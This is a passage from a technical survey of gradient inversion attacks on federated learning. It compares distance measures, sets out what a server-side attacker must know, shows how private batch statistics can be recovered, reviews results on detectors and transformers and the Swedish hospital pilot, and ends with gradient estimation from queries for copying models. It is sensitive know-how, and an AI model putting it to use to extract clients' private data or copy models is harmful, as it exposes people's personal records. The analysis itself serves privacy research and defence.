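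This matters little in image classification, where the attacker can usually read the label from the last layer, but in forecasting the "label" is itself a series of private numbers. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attacked models that predict future values, such as a household's electricity use, from past ones. On convolutional and fully connected models, an attack with Euclidean distance recovered both the past and the future values well, while two attacks with cosine distance gave noisier future values. The paper concludes that the attacker needs the gradient's length to recover the future values. The attacks also differ in other ways, but the example above suggests that this explanation is right. The paper's own attack uses L1 distance, which also takes the length into account.

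### Small entries and early layers

Researchers working on transformers moved away from Euclidean distance for a different reason. In *TAG*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021) noticed that most entries of a transformer's gradient are often close to zero while a few are large, both in pre-trained models and in models whose random starting weights came from a normal distribution. Early in a Euclidean search, the few large entries account for nearly all of the distance.

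Suppose a gradient has 10,000 entries, of which 10 are wrong by 1 and the other 9,990 are wrong by 0.01. The small errors make up about 9% of the squared Euclidean distance but 91% of the L1 distance. TAG's distance adds the two kinds together, layer by layer:

$$D(g, h) = \sum_l \Big( \|g_l - h_l\|_2 + \alpha_l\, \|g_l - h_l\|_1 \Big)$$

Here $g_l$ and $h_l$ are the parts of the gradients for layer $l$. The first term is the unsquared Euclidean distance, and the second is the L1 distance. The weight $\alpha_l$ is larger for early layers because they are closer to the private text.

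Deng and colleagues report that, on 100 sentences with BERT as the model, TAG recovered about 1.5 times as many tokens as Zhu and colleagues' original attack and scored about 2.7 times as high on pairs of adjacent words. They also print two sample sentences and say that TAG recovered more than twice as many words. This is true of one sentence, where TAG found 11 of the 16 words and the original attack found 5, but not of the other, where TAG found 14 of 20 and the original attack found 13.

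TAG changes the distance and the layer weights together, so these results don't show which of the two helped. The layer weights also need tuning for each model. In a test on a single sentence, TAG recovered about 50% of the tokens when the model's starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, and 33% when it was 0.03. With uniformly distributed starting weights, recovery instead rose with the spread, from 36% for the narrowest range to 60% for the widest.

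In *LAMP*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022) ran their attack on text with both TAG's distance and a cosine distance averaged over layers. Which distance worked better depended on the dataset, so they chose between them for each setting. Their intuition is that L1 distance is less sensitive to outliers, while cosine distance suits small gradients.

### Deriving the distance from the noise

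An earlier paper from the same group, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, offers a principled way to choose. A client may deliberately perturb its gradient before sending it, to protect its data. The attacker then sees a noisy gradient $g$ and wants the input $x$ that most probably led to it. By Bayes' rule, this is the $x$ that maximises

$$\log p(g \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

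The first term is how likely the observed gradient would be if $x$ were the input. The second is the prior, or how plausible $x$ is in itself. (Strictly, the attacker in this framework wants a guess within some small distance of the private input, so the best guess is the centre of the most probable small region.)

If the client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry, then

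$$\log p(g \mid x) = \text{constant} - \frac{\|g - h(x)\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $h(x)$ is the true gradient at $x$. Maximising this means minimising squared Euclidean distance. If all inputs are equally plausible beforehand, the result is exactly Zhu and colleagues' original objective. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. With scale $b$, it gives

$$\log p(g \mid x) = \text{constant} - \frac{\|g - h(x)\|_1}{b}$$

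and the attacker should minimise L1 distance instead.

The noise determines which guess is better in the earlier comparison between one error of 1 and four errors of 0.4. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the guess with four small errors makes the observed gradient about 1.2 times as likely as the other guess does. Under Laplace noise with a scale of 1, the guess with one large error makes it about 1.8 times as likely, because large deviations are less surprising than under Gaussian noise.

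The formulas also determine how much the gradient should count relative to the prior. A noisier gradient means a larger $\sigma$ or $b$, so the attacker should rely more on the prior. If the noise varies by layer, the same reasoning gives a weighted sum over layers, in which very noisy layers get almost no weight.

Cosine distance fits less neatly. Balunović and colleagues derive it from a noise distribution that makes sense only if gradients have a limited length, as when clients clip them (shorten any gradient above a maximum length). Their printed formula has a minus sign before the similarity, presumably by mistake, since it would make the best-matching gradients the least likely. Clipping does give an intuitive reason to use cosine distance, because a client that shortens its gradient to a fixed length removes information about the original length, which cosine distance ignores anyway.

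The account makes strong assumptions that the attacker knows exactly what kind of noise the client adds and how much, and how private inputs are distributed. Nobody can write down the true distribution of photographs, so in practice Balunović and colleagues substitute a smoothness prior with a tuned weight. They also replace the average over a small region with a single sample. The theory also assumes that the search will find the best $x$.

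If the client adds no noise, the likelihood provides no basis for preferring one distance to another. It is zero for any guess whose gradient doesn't match exactly, and every proper distance ranks an exact match first. When one distance works better on noise-free gradients, the reason must be how it affects the search for a match or how it interacts with the prior.

### Experiments that change only the distance

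Most published comparisons change several things at once. For example, when Geiping and colleagues compared their attack with the original approach on 100 images, they changed the distance, the optimiser and the prior.

Geiping and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the distance, using a trained ResNet-18. Switching from cosine to Euclidean distance lowered the average PSNR from 20.12 dB to 15.13 dB, with standard errors of 1.02 and 0.70. That is a big difference, though it comes from only ten images. Part of it may also reflect tuning, if they chose the prior's weight for cosine distance and kept it for Euclidean distance.

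Balunović and colleagues ran a more careful comparison. They attacked the gradients of single images from a small convolutional network, before training and after 500 steps. They used the same optimiser and type of prior for every distance, but tuned the learning rate, the prior's weight and the use of layer weights separately for each, choosing from 480 combinations. The client added Gaussian or Laplace noise to the gradient, in some cases after setting a random half of its entries to zero. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels over 100 CIFAR-10 images, before training and after 500 steps. In the last column, the attacker uses the formula derived from the noise.

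| Perturbation | Squared Euclidean | L1 | Cosine | Derived from the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.81 / 18.64 | 21.49 / 18.00 | 21.53 / 18.34 | 21.86 / 17.94 |
| Laplace noise | 21.02 / 18.37 | 21.89 / 19.11 | 20.87 / 18.02 | 21.87 / 18.41 |
| Half zeroed, Gaussian noise | 16.60 / 15.61 | 16.20 / 15.27 | 18.73 / 16.74 | 20.73 / 18.67 |
| Half zeroed, Laplace noise | 16.25 / 15.32 | 16.13 / 15.24 | 17.40 / 15.51 | 20.54 / 18.51 |

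Among the three standard distances, squared Euclidean distance does best under Gaussian noise and L1 under Laplace noise, as the theory predicts. The same is true on MNIST, so the prediction holds in all eight cases.

The margins are small, however. L1 distance leads by about 0.7 to 1.1 dB under Laplace noise, and squared Euclidean distance by only about 0.3 dB under Gaussian noise. Under Gaussian noise, the formula in the last column differs from squared Euclidean distance only by a constant factor, yet the two results after 500 steps are 0.7 dB apart. Tuning evidently matters at least as much as the choice of distance. Under Laplace noise, L1 distance scores slightly higher than the derived attack each time, although Balunović and colleagues write that the derived attack does best in every case except Gaussian noise.

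Zeroing entries makes a much bigger difference. The standard distances lose several decibels because they treat the zeros as real gradient values. The derived formula, which allows for the chance that any entry is just noise around zero, loses little. Cosine distance is the best of the other three, again on both datasets. This may be because zeroing half the entries makes the gradient shorter. On average, the scaled copy of the true gradient closest to the damaged one in squared Euclidean distance is half as long as the true gradient. A Euclidean search therefore favours gradients that are too short, while cosine distance doesn't depend on length.

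Balunović and colleagues also tested attacks on artificial data, so that they knew the input distribution exactly. Each input was a list of 20 Gaussian random numbers, and the client added Laplace noise. The attack that assumed the right distribution for both inputs and noise got clearly closer to the private input than three attacks that assumed the wrong distribution for one or both.

These results don't contradict Geiping and colleagues' 5 dB advantage for cosine distance, because they measured it on a fully trained network with unperturbed gradients. Nobody seems to have repeated their test on a larger scale with each distance tuned separately. Cosine distance remains the usual choice for images. Bouros and Liavas use it in their 2026 attack, and so do Valadi and colleagues, who treat layer weights as another setting to tune.

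The best distance also depends on the optimiser. *MAGIA* (2025), an attack on the averaged gradient of a batch, keeps Euclidean distance because it uses L-BFGS, and combining L-BFGS with cosine distance can make the search's own gradients explode. This fits the poor result that Geiping and colleagues got from the same combination. One possible cause is that when the guess's gradient is very short, a tiny change to the guess can greatly change the gradient's direction.

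### When a small distance misleads

It is tempting to judge a reconstruction by how small the final distance is, since the attacker can't see the private data. But a small distance guarantees very little. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, derive a bound that makes this clear:

$$\|x' - x\| \ge \frac{1}{C}\,\|h - g\|$$

Here $x'$ is the guess, $x$ is the private input, and $C$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the input changes. (Strictly speaking, a ReLU network has no such limit, because its gradient jumps when a neuron switches on or off.) If $C$ is 10 and the gradients are 2 apart, the inputs are at least 0.2 apart. A large gradient distance therefore proves that the guess is wrong. If the gradients are equal, the lower bound is 0, so the guess may still be wrong.

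A small gradient distance indicates a correct guess only if different inputs have clearly different gradients, and often they don't. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports high cosine similarity between the gradients of individual images and those of batches in which every image has the same label. The more images in a batch share an image's label, the closer the batch's gradient is to that image's own. A guess may therefore reach a low cosine distance largely because it has the right label. Text has the same problem. Balunović and colleagues point out in their work on LAMP that "weather is nice" and "nice weather is" can have similar gradient distances.

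The distance that indicates a good match also varies between networks. Valadi and colleagues attacked YOLOv8-nano, a compact network that finds objects in photographs. In one configuration, the cosine distance changed by only about 0.0000000001 between random noise and the private image. On most networks, a distance that small would look like a perfect match, but here random noise achieves it. The difference is also too small for single precision, the number format most neural networks use, and the attack produced a uniform image in that format. In double precision, the search could follow such small differences and recovered faint but visible structure.

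Valadi and colleagues propose a test, for researchers who know the private image, of whether minimising the distance leads towards it. They move in a straight line from random noise towards the private image. At points along the way, they check whether a step towards the image lowers the cosine distance more than any of ten random steps of the same length. For YOLOv8-nano in the configuration above, no random step did better. For DETR, another object detector, a random step did better 91% of the time, and the attack recovered nothing recognisable.

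Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the attack will work. On a version of the image classifier ConvNeXt-T, random steps did better just 1% of the time, but the attack recovered recognisable content only when it started close to the private image.

### Distances for copying a model

The distance that worked best for recovering images may not work for recovering parameters. An attacker who already knows the parameters may lose little by ignoring a gradient's length, but one who is trying to recover them may have no other information to use.

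The earlier linear model has weights (1, 2), and the known example has input (3, 1) and correct answer 3. The parameter gradient is (6, 2), and only its length and sign depend on the weights. Weights of (10, 10) would give an output of 40 and a gradient of (111, 37). The squared Euclidean distance between the two gradients is 12,250, but the cosine distance is zero, as it is for any weights whose output is above 3. A search that minimised cosine distance could therefore stop at any of these weights without recovering (1, 2).

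With input gradients, the loss of information is less severe. The input gradient of this model's output is (1, 2), and a copy with weights (10, 20) has a cosine distance of zero from it. If the model is a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of its output, the copy gives the same label on every input, so its fidelity is 100%, but its outputs are ten times too large. Cosine distance could therefore be good enough if the attacker only wants the labels, at least for a model this simple, but not if the attacker wants functional equivalence.

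Parameter gradients can also differ between equivalent networks. If the derivatives for a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, multiplying the incoming weight and bias by ten and dividing the outgoing weight by ten changes those derivatives to 0.1 and 10. The squared Euclidean distance between the two gradients is about 82, and the cosine distance is about 0.29. An attacker who wants the target's actual parameter values needs a distance that reflects this difference. For an attacker who only wants a working copy, the difference is irrelevant, and input gradients are better to compare.

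Milli et al. and Li et al. used squared Euclidean distance to copy models from input gradients. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of distances for that purpose.

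## What must the attacker know for data recovery to work?

To test a guess, the attacker has to compute the gradient the client would have sent if the guess were the private data. This requires the model, the loss function, the labels and several details of how the client ran its training step. If one of these is wrong, even a correct guess may produce a gradient that doesn't match the observed one.

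In federated learning, the server has most of this information because it organises the training. Carletti and colleagues assume the server knows the shared model, every client's update, the learning task, the type and resolution of the data, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local steps.

| What the attacker needs | Who has it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Server and clients | The attacker can't compute a comparable gradient |
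| Parameters at the start of the client's training | Server and participating clients | The attacker faces joint recovery, which rarely has a unique answer |
| Loss function | Server and clients | The attacker has to guess it from the task |
| Labels | Client only | The attacker can often read them from the last layer, unless classes repeat |
| Batch size | Client, and the server if it sets the schedule | The attacker has to try several sizes |
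| Number of local steps | Client, and the server if it sets the schedule | The attacker can't reproduce the client's update |
| Normalisation statistics of the private batch | Client only, though running averages may reach the server | Recovery gets worse or fails |
| One client's own update | Client, and the server unless secure aggregation hides it | The attacker sees a sum, which acts like a much larger batch |
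| Enough numerical precision | Attacker for the search, client for the update | Every guess seems to match equally well |

Encrypted connections stop eavesdroppers, but the server can still read what clients send. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, advise assuming that everything the server stores or exchanges with clients, including configuration files and normalisation statistics, is compromised.

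Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and the client can keep secret which ones were off. This gives little protection in small batches. Valadi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland in which the attacker could work out which neurons were off if the batch had fewer than four examples.

### Honest and malicious servers

An honest-but-curious server sends out the correct model and averages the updates as it should. It runs the attack afterwards on its own machines, so the clients cannot detect it.

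A malicious server changes the model or training procedure to make the gradients more revealing. For example, it can insert a wide linear layer. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron in that layer, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives that image rather than a blend of several. A malicious server can choose weights that make such neurons likely, whereas an honest server relies on chance. It can also add more neurons for larger batches, so a large batch offers less protection against a malicious server than against an honest one.

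But a malicious server has to send the altered model to the clients it is attacking. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that each client run a statistical check on the parameters before it starts training. The paper describes this as a defence against all known attacks of this kind, including those that learn to make subtle changes, and argues that such checks keep these attacks from seriously threatening practical systems. Valadi and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by the group behind GUIDE that found that clients can detect these manipulations.

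This is reassuring only if the clients run the check. On a phone, the company that operates the server may also supply the software that would run it. Even a detector that catches every known attack may miss a new one.

### When the server doesn't know the batch statistics

Even an honest server may not know everything in the table. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of how attacks perform without some of this information. They noticed that Geiping and colleagues' attack relied on the labels and the batch normalisation statistics, neither of which a client needs to share.

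During training, a batch normalisation layer rescales activations by subtracting the mean of the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation. If a batch produces activations of 1 and 5, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 2, and the layer outputs −1 and 1, ignoring the scale and shift that the layer also learns. A batch with activations of 11 and 15 gives the same outputs. Later layers therefore receive the same inputs from both batches, and an attacker who looks only at those layers' gradients can't tell the batches apart. An attacker who also knows that the mean was 3 can rule out the second batch.

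Geiping and colleagues' code gave the attacker the exact mean and variance of the private batch at every such layer. Huang and colleagues instead gave the attacker only averages over all the training data, and tried two ways of using them:

- The attacker normalised the guesses with these averages, as if they were the batch's own statistics. The reconstructions were poor.
- The attacker normalised the guesses with the guesses' own statistics and added a penalty for straying from the averages. This worked much better on a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, although some details were still missing. On a single ImageNet photograph, the attack recovered nothing recognisable.

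Losing the exact statistics changes the scores less on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18 and known labels, the average LPIPS (lower means closer to the original) rose from 0.41 to 0.49 for batches of 16 and from 0.45 to 0.48 for batches of 32. The paper's main results give 0.45 for what appears to be the same setting as the 0.41, so differences of this size may not mean much. The score for the best-recovered image in each test worsened more, from 0.21 to 0.30 and from 0.18 to 0.29. The loss seems to matter most for large images and for images that would otherwise be recovered well.

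The attacker also lacked the labels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a batch of 16 always repeats at least one, and the methods for reading labels from the last layer don't reveal how many images share a class. Huang and colleagues had the attacker search for the labels and images together, and the recovered images were worse. They show this on one batch and give no score.

Some networks are shallow enough to do without batch normalisation, and others use a fixed mean and variance. In both cases the client has no batch statistics to hide, and Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption about what the attacker knows is realistic.

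### Working out the exact statistics

Many clients do share something about their normalisation. A batch normalisation layer keeps a running average of the means it has seen, for use after training, and the client may send this average back with the rest of the model. Earlier attacks pushed the guesses towards this running average. Valadi and colleagues realised that the server can do better. In their study, first posted in August 2025 and revised in 2026, they recover the private batch's own mean from the update rule

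$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1 - \rho)\,\mu_{\text{old}} + \rho\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

Here $\rho$ is usually 0.1. The server sent $\mu_{\text{old}}$ to the client and gets $\mu_{\text{new}}$ back, so it can solve for the batch mean, which is $10\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\mu_{\text{old}}$. If the server sent a mean of 2 and received 2.3, the private batch had a mean of 23 − 18 = 5. Earlier attacks would have steered the guesses towards 2.3, most of which comes from the server's own mean. The server can recover the variance in the same way, after a small correction for batch size.

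The calculation is exact only for a single local step. After two steps, the running average combines the means of two batches, and the server has only one equation to solve for both.

Valadi and colleagues tested this on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images with two versions of ResNet-18 that differ only in the order of operations. The pre-activation version normalises before each convolution, and the post-activation version after it. The scores are SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

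| Statistics the attacker used | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | Post-activation ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact batch statistics | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| Estimates from other images | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Running averages, as in earlier attacks | 0.030 | 0.013 |

The exact statistics helped in both cases, but Valadi and colleagues report recognisable content only from the pre-activation network. That judgement rests largely on visual inspection, because the SSIM scores are all very low and don't separate success from failure here. The useless reconstructions from the post-activation network score 0.041, higher than some recognisable ones from the pre-activation network.

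The second row also shows that a client can't rely on withholding its running averages to protect its data. Estimates from other images worked better than the averages. However, the attacker had chosen the estimates that gave the best reconstruction, which is hard to do without seeing the private image.

### Is there a path to the image?

When an attack fails, either the gradient doesn't lead to the private image or the optimiser failed to reach it. Valadi and colleagues designed their probe to help distinguish these cases. It follows a straight path from random noise to the private image and compares steps along the path with random steps of the same length. The comparison is needed because each step along the path removes noise as well as adding the image, so the gradient distance might fall only because there is less noise. The random steps are smooth patterns, because pixel-by-pixel noise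 would hardly ever lower the distance and would make the test too easy to pass.

The result is the share of comparisons in which the best random step lowers the distance more than the step towards the private image does. A share near 0% means the distance clearly guides an optimiser towards the private image, while a share near 100% means it gives no guidance to an optimiser that starts from noise. A full probe takes about 4,000 forward and backward passes, while a single attack takes around 10,000 rounds, each with two backward passes.

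Valadi and colleagues used the probe in what they believe is the first study of gradient inversion on object detectors. They gave the attacker one image per batch and the correct labels.

| Detector | Random step wins, training mode | Random step wins, inference mode | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 97% | 0% | Faint structure, in inference mode only |
| RetinaNet | 88% | 68% | Nothing recognisable |
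| DETR | 91% | 91% | Nothing recognisable |

In training mode, batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current input, even if that input is a single image. In inference mode, it uses fixed averages, so the layer multiplies by one constant and adds another. Activations of 1 and 5 then give different outputs from 11 and 15, so the output keeps more information about the image. The post-activation ResNet-18 also became vulnerable when its clients computed gradients in inference mode. DETR's result is the same in both modes because its batch normalisation always uses fixed averages.

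In training mode, a step straight towards the private image increased the gradient distance at 52% of the points for YOLOv8-nano, 36% for RetinaNet and 47% for DETR, so a better optimiser would not help much.

The attack also fails on RetinaNet in inference mode, but there the distance does favour the private image over roughly the last 30% of the path. An attacker who already had a good rough picture might therefore be able to complete the recovery. The reported attack started from random noise, so it shows only that RetinaNet resists attacks of that kind.

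The one successful attack on a detector did not run YOLOv8-nano in training mode, the mode normally used to train it. The network also had random, untrained weights.

### A false failure from rounding

The attack on YOLOv8-nano only worked in double precision, because the cosine similarity is almost exactly 1 along the whole path and varies by only 10⁻¹⁰. Just below 1, single-precision numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, some 600 times that variation, so all the guesses can round to the same score and leave the search with no useful direction. Double-precision numbers are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart there, which is close enough to register the variation.

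Someone who ran this attack in single precision would wrongly conclude that the network was safe. Valadi and colleagues say nobody had reported this problem before, so some earlier attacks may have failed for the same reason.

The attacker can choose double precision for the search but can't restore precision that the client has discarded. If the client rounds its gradient to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, each entry can be off by up to 0.4%. This rounding alone creates a cosine distance of roughly one millionth, about 10,000 times the variation that the attacker needs to detect. Valadi and colleagues didn't test this, but the rounding would probably make the attack on YOLOv8-nano fail.

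### Modern image classifiers

Valadi and colleagues also attacked five more recent classifiers trained on ImageNet, again with one image per batch and known labels. They switched off dropout and estimated the normalisation statistics from other images. They then repeated the attack on versions adapted to the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

| Network | ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 pixels |
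|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Rough structure and colours | Accurate from any starting point |
| SwinV2-T | Weak traces of colour | Accurate from any starting point |
| ConvNeXt-T | Weak traces of colour | Recognisable only from a start near the true image |
| MaxViT-T | Almost pure noise | Recognisable only from a start near the true image |
| ViT-B/16 | Almost pure noise | Recognisable only from a start near the true image |

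Swin-T was the only network that leaked recognisable structure from a full-size photograph. Adding a second image to the batch turned the reconstruction almost entirely into noise.

The results on small images show why an attack that works in experiments may not work elsewhere. The first layers of these networks normally shrink the image greatly. ConvNeXt-T's first layer moves four pixels at a time, which reduces a 32 by 32 image to an 8 by 8 grid. That is too coarse for good accuracy, so the adapted version moves one pixel at a time and keeps the full grid. In its normal form, SwinV2-T resists the attack, but after such a change the attack recovers its images completely.

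In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker started from mixtures of the private image and noise, to test how much a good prior could help. No real attacker has such a starting point. For MaxViT-T, the final LPIPS worsened from 0.014 to 0.131 as the starting image got noisier. The reconstruction was about as good as the starting image, and Valadi and colleagues attribute much of the improvement over the noisy start to the smoothness prior, which removes noise whether or not the gradient helps.

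Valadi and colleagues suggest that, across these results, normalisation hinders the attack when it depends on the current input and helps the attack when it is fixed. The normalisation layer's position also matters. Swin-T normalises before each block and SwinV2-T normalises after it, the same contrast as between the two ResNets. They present this as a pattern rather than a cause, because RetinaNet resists the attack even with fixed normalisation, and SwinV2-T differs from Swin-T in other ways too.

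### Does this make reconstruction improbable?

Valadi and colleagues conclude that, for image classification and detection, reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server "appears improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations, even at batch size one". They searched thoroughly, with 30 runs per architecture on ImageNet and automatic tuning of the attack, but used only one target image per setting. They picked the ImageNet photograph from five candidates because it leaked most from Swin-T, and a different photograph might have leaked more from ViT-B/16.

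The probe doesn't help with 224 by 224 images, because random steps never beat the step towards the image on any network, including those that resisted the attack. The evidence for full-size photographs therefore consists of failed attacks.

Valadi and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of information in the gradients, which seems too strong, at least for the transformers. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters, so a single gradient contains hundreds of numbers for every pixel value in the image. Many of those numbers may be redundant, but the experiments show only that gradient matching couldn't use them.

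*APRIL* (2021) gives a reason to expect that some of the information is there. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other in self-attention layers. Let $z$ be the input to such a layer, and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ the three weight matrices that it multiplies by $z$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\, z^{\top} = Q^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q} + K^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial K} + V^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial V}$$

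The server can compute the right-hand side of the equation because it has the weights and their gradients. If it also knows $\partial L/\partial z$, it has linear equations for $z$ and may not need a search. A vision transformer usually adds a learned position signal to each patch, and if the sum goes straight into the attention layer, the gradient of the position signal is exactly $\partial L/\partial z$. Standard transformers add a shortcut around the layer and normalise its input. Either change breaks this simple equation, so the result applies to certain designs and is not a general attack on ViT-B/16.

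GradViT is a 2022 attack by Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues. According to Valadi and colleagues, it reconstructs 224 by 224 pixel photographs from the gradients of vision transformers, and Hatamizadeh's team found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks. The attacker uses a separate, pre-trained convolutional network as a prior, and adjusts the guessed images to bring their normalisation statistics in that network closer to those of real photographs.

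Both results can be right, because Valadi and colleagues exclude learned priors and say their conclusions do not cover GradViT. They argue that a server in a privacy-sensitive federation may not have suitable data to train such a prior. This is reasonable for rare medical scans but less convincing for ordinary photographs, since anyone can download a network trained on ImageNet. As with generative priors, some of the detail in GradViT's pictures may come from the prior rather than the client's data.

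Valadi and colleagues also exclude the Cocktail Party Attack, which they group with attacks by malicious servers. In Carletti and colleagues' experiments, however, an honest-but-curious server could run the attack because VGG-16 already has the fully connected layers it needs. VGG-16 is an old design, so this doesn't contradict a conclusion about modern networks, but it means an honest server isn't limited to the kind of attack that Valadi and colleagues tested.

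Not every client uses a modern model. Hospitals often use small convolutional networks on low-resolution images, and Valadi and colleagues warn that these setups resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Hatamizadeh and colleagues had already reported recovering medical images from clients they call "high-risk", even when the client updated its normalisation statistics and sent its update only after a full pass through its data. Valadi and colleagues respond that these reconstructions depend heavily on the attacker knowing what such scans look like.

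*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) presents an attack on vision transformers that clients fine-tune with LoRA. It notes that few researchers had studied whether an attacker can recover pixels in this setting without tampering with the weights.

Researchers also disagree about whether a batch of one image ever occurs. Huang et al. and Carletti et al. call it unrealistic. *CENSOR* (2025) points out that some clients in a large federation have only one or a few examples, and that such a client is at particular risk if it takes part early in training. Someone who has just installed an app could easily be in that position.

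### What the systematic reviews found

According to Valadi and colleagues, three reviews from 2025 all found that gradient inversion is much more constrained in realistic settings than the early demonstrations implied.

In *On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how well attacks work in practice and proposed estimating a network's vulnerability from how smoothly the gradient changes around the private image. This estimate describes only the area near that image, but an attacker has to reach it from far away, so Valadi and colleagues built a probe that covers the whole path.

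Carletti and colleagues, in a separate paper from GUIDE, classified attacks by what they assume about the attacker and found that modern attacks differ mainly in those assumptions, not in the objective. Valadi and colleagues go further and argue that most of the apparent progress since 2019 has come from easier conditions, such as inference mode, small images or a pre-trained prior. Their recovery of the exact normalisation statistics is an exception, since it extracts more information from the same observations.

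The third review, by Guo and colleagues, is *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, which compares the families of attack experimentally.

### The Swedish hospital pilot

These assumptions mattered to a regulator in autumn 2022, when the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, which wanted to train a model together by federated learning. The model would use variables such as sex, age and length of stay to predict whether a heart-failure patient would be back in hospital within 30 days.

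IMY's final report on the pilot, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), concluded that federated learning between two healthcare providers could disclose one provider's patient data to the other. IMY's *English Summary* describes extracting the data as "possible, albeit cumbersome". The providers thought an attacker would need specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks of work.

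IMY based this on two attacks, neither of which is gradient inversion. Both start from the finished shared model and the attacking provider's own patient data:

- In membership inference, the attacker trains a second model to recognise how the shared model responds to patients it has trained on, and uses it to test whether a particular record was in the training data.
- In model inversion, the attacker changes the values in a made-up record until the shared model predicts readmission with near certainty.

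In describing model inversion, IMY treats a prediction near 100% as a sign that the record was probably in the training data. This is weak evidence, because a good model should also give high probabilities to very sick patients it has never seen. Membership inference is more worrying than model inversion, because just learning that someone was in the data reveals that they have heart failure.

The pilot used no real patient data, and IMY did not report carrying out either attack. Its conclusion was partly legal, because the providers need a legal basis for disclosure if it can't be ruled out, and Swedish patient data are generally secret. IMY did not assess whether any exception to secrecy applied, and it stressed that the conclusion doesn't hold for every form of federated learning.

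With only two participants, each provider can also work out the other's weights if the server returns a plain average, a problem that IMY's report doesn't discuss. For example, a provider whose own weight is 4 and who receives an average of 5 knows that the other sent 6. Each provider therefore sees the other's individual update, just as the server does, although that update combines many local training steps.

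Valadi and colleagues describe the case somewhat differently. They write that IMY's concern was exposure through gradient inversion attacks, and that the project "was not extended" as a result. IMY's report does not name these attacks or mention that outcome. It records that the providers found the guidance valuable and expected to use it in further work. The project may still have ended later for the reason Valadi and colleagues give.

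Valadi and colleagues tested images, but the pilot concerned tables of patient records, so their experiments can't settle the hospitals' question. They acknowledge this limitation and leave the question open for other kinds of data. Their study also has links to the pilot. One author works at AI Sweden, the national AI centre that supported the two providers, and the code is part of LeakPro, which AI Sweden describes as a follow-up to IMY's pilot. Several other authors work at Scaleout Systems, and some of them helped develop the federated-learning framework FEDn.

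Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning. Valadi and colleagues cite a 2026 government inquiry as part of a shift towards treating it as a way to share data responsibly, provided that someone first assesses the specific privacy risks.

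## Can gradients be estimated from outputs alone?

An ordinary prediction service returns no gradients, but its customers choose the inputs. An attacker can change an input slightly, measure how much the output changes, and calculate a slope. Enough of these slopes give an estimate of the input gradient, which can help the attacker copy the model. Gradient inversion needs the parameter gradient, which the attacker can't estimate this way without being able to change the target's parameters.

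### Finite differences

The simplest estimate changes one input value at a time:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + \varepsilon e_i) - f(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small step and $e_i$ is the direction that changes only the $i$th input value. The earlier linear model with weights (1, 2) outputs 5 at the input (3, 1). Raising only the first value to 3.1 gives 5.1, a slope of 1, and raising only the second to 1.1 gives 5.2, a slope of 2. Three output queries are enough to recover the gradient (1, 2), which for this model is the full list of weights.

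The method needs one query at the starting point and one more for each input value. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 3,073 queries. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image takes 150,529. If the service returns a score for every class, the same queries give the gradients of all the scores.

The step size is a compromise. A large step may cross a ReLU boundary and mix two different slopes, while the service's rounding can hide the effect of a small step. If the slope is 0.5 and the step is 0.001, the output changes by 0.0005, and a service that reports two decimal places will usually return the same number for both queries.

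### Random directions

An attacker who can live with a rough gradient can move all the input values at once, in a few random directions. Researchers call this zeroth-order estimation, because it uses only the function's values and none of its derivatives:

$$\hat\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{f(x + \varepsilon u_i) - f(x)}{\varepsilon}\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1, $m$ is the number of directions, and $d$ is the number of input values. The estimate takes $m + 1$ queries, regardless of the image's size. The factor $d$ is needed because a slope times its direction is, on average, only $1/d$ of the true gradient.

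For the linear model, suppose the first direction is (0.6, 0.8). The slope along it is 0.6·1 + 0.8·2 = 2.2, and the estimate is 2 · 2.2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52). The direction (−0.8, 0.6) has a slope of 0.4 and gives (−0.64, 0.48). The average of the two estimates is exactly the gradient, (1, 2), because the directions are at right angles. Random directions usually aren't, so their average only approximates the gradient.

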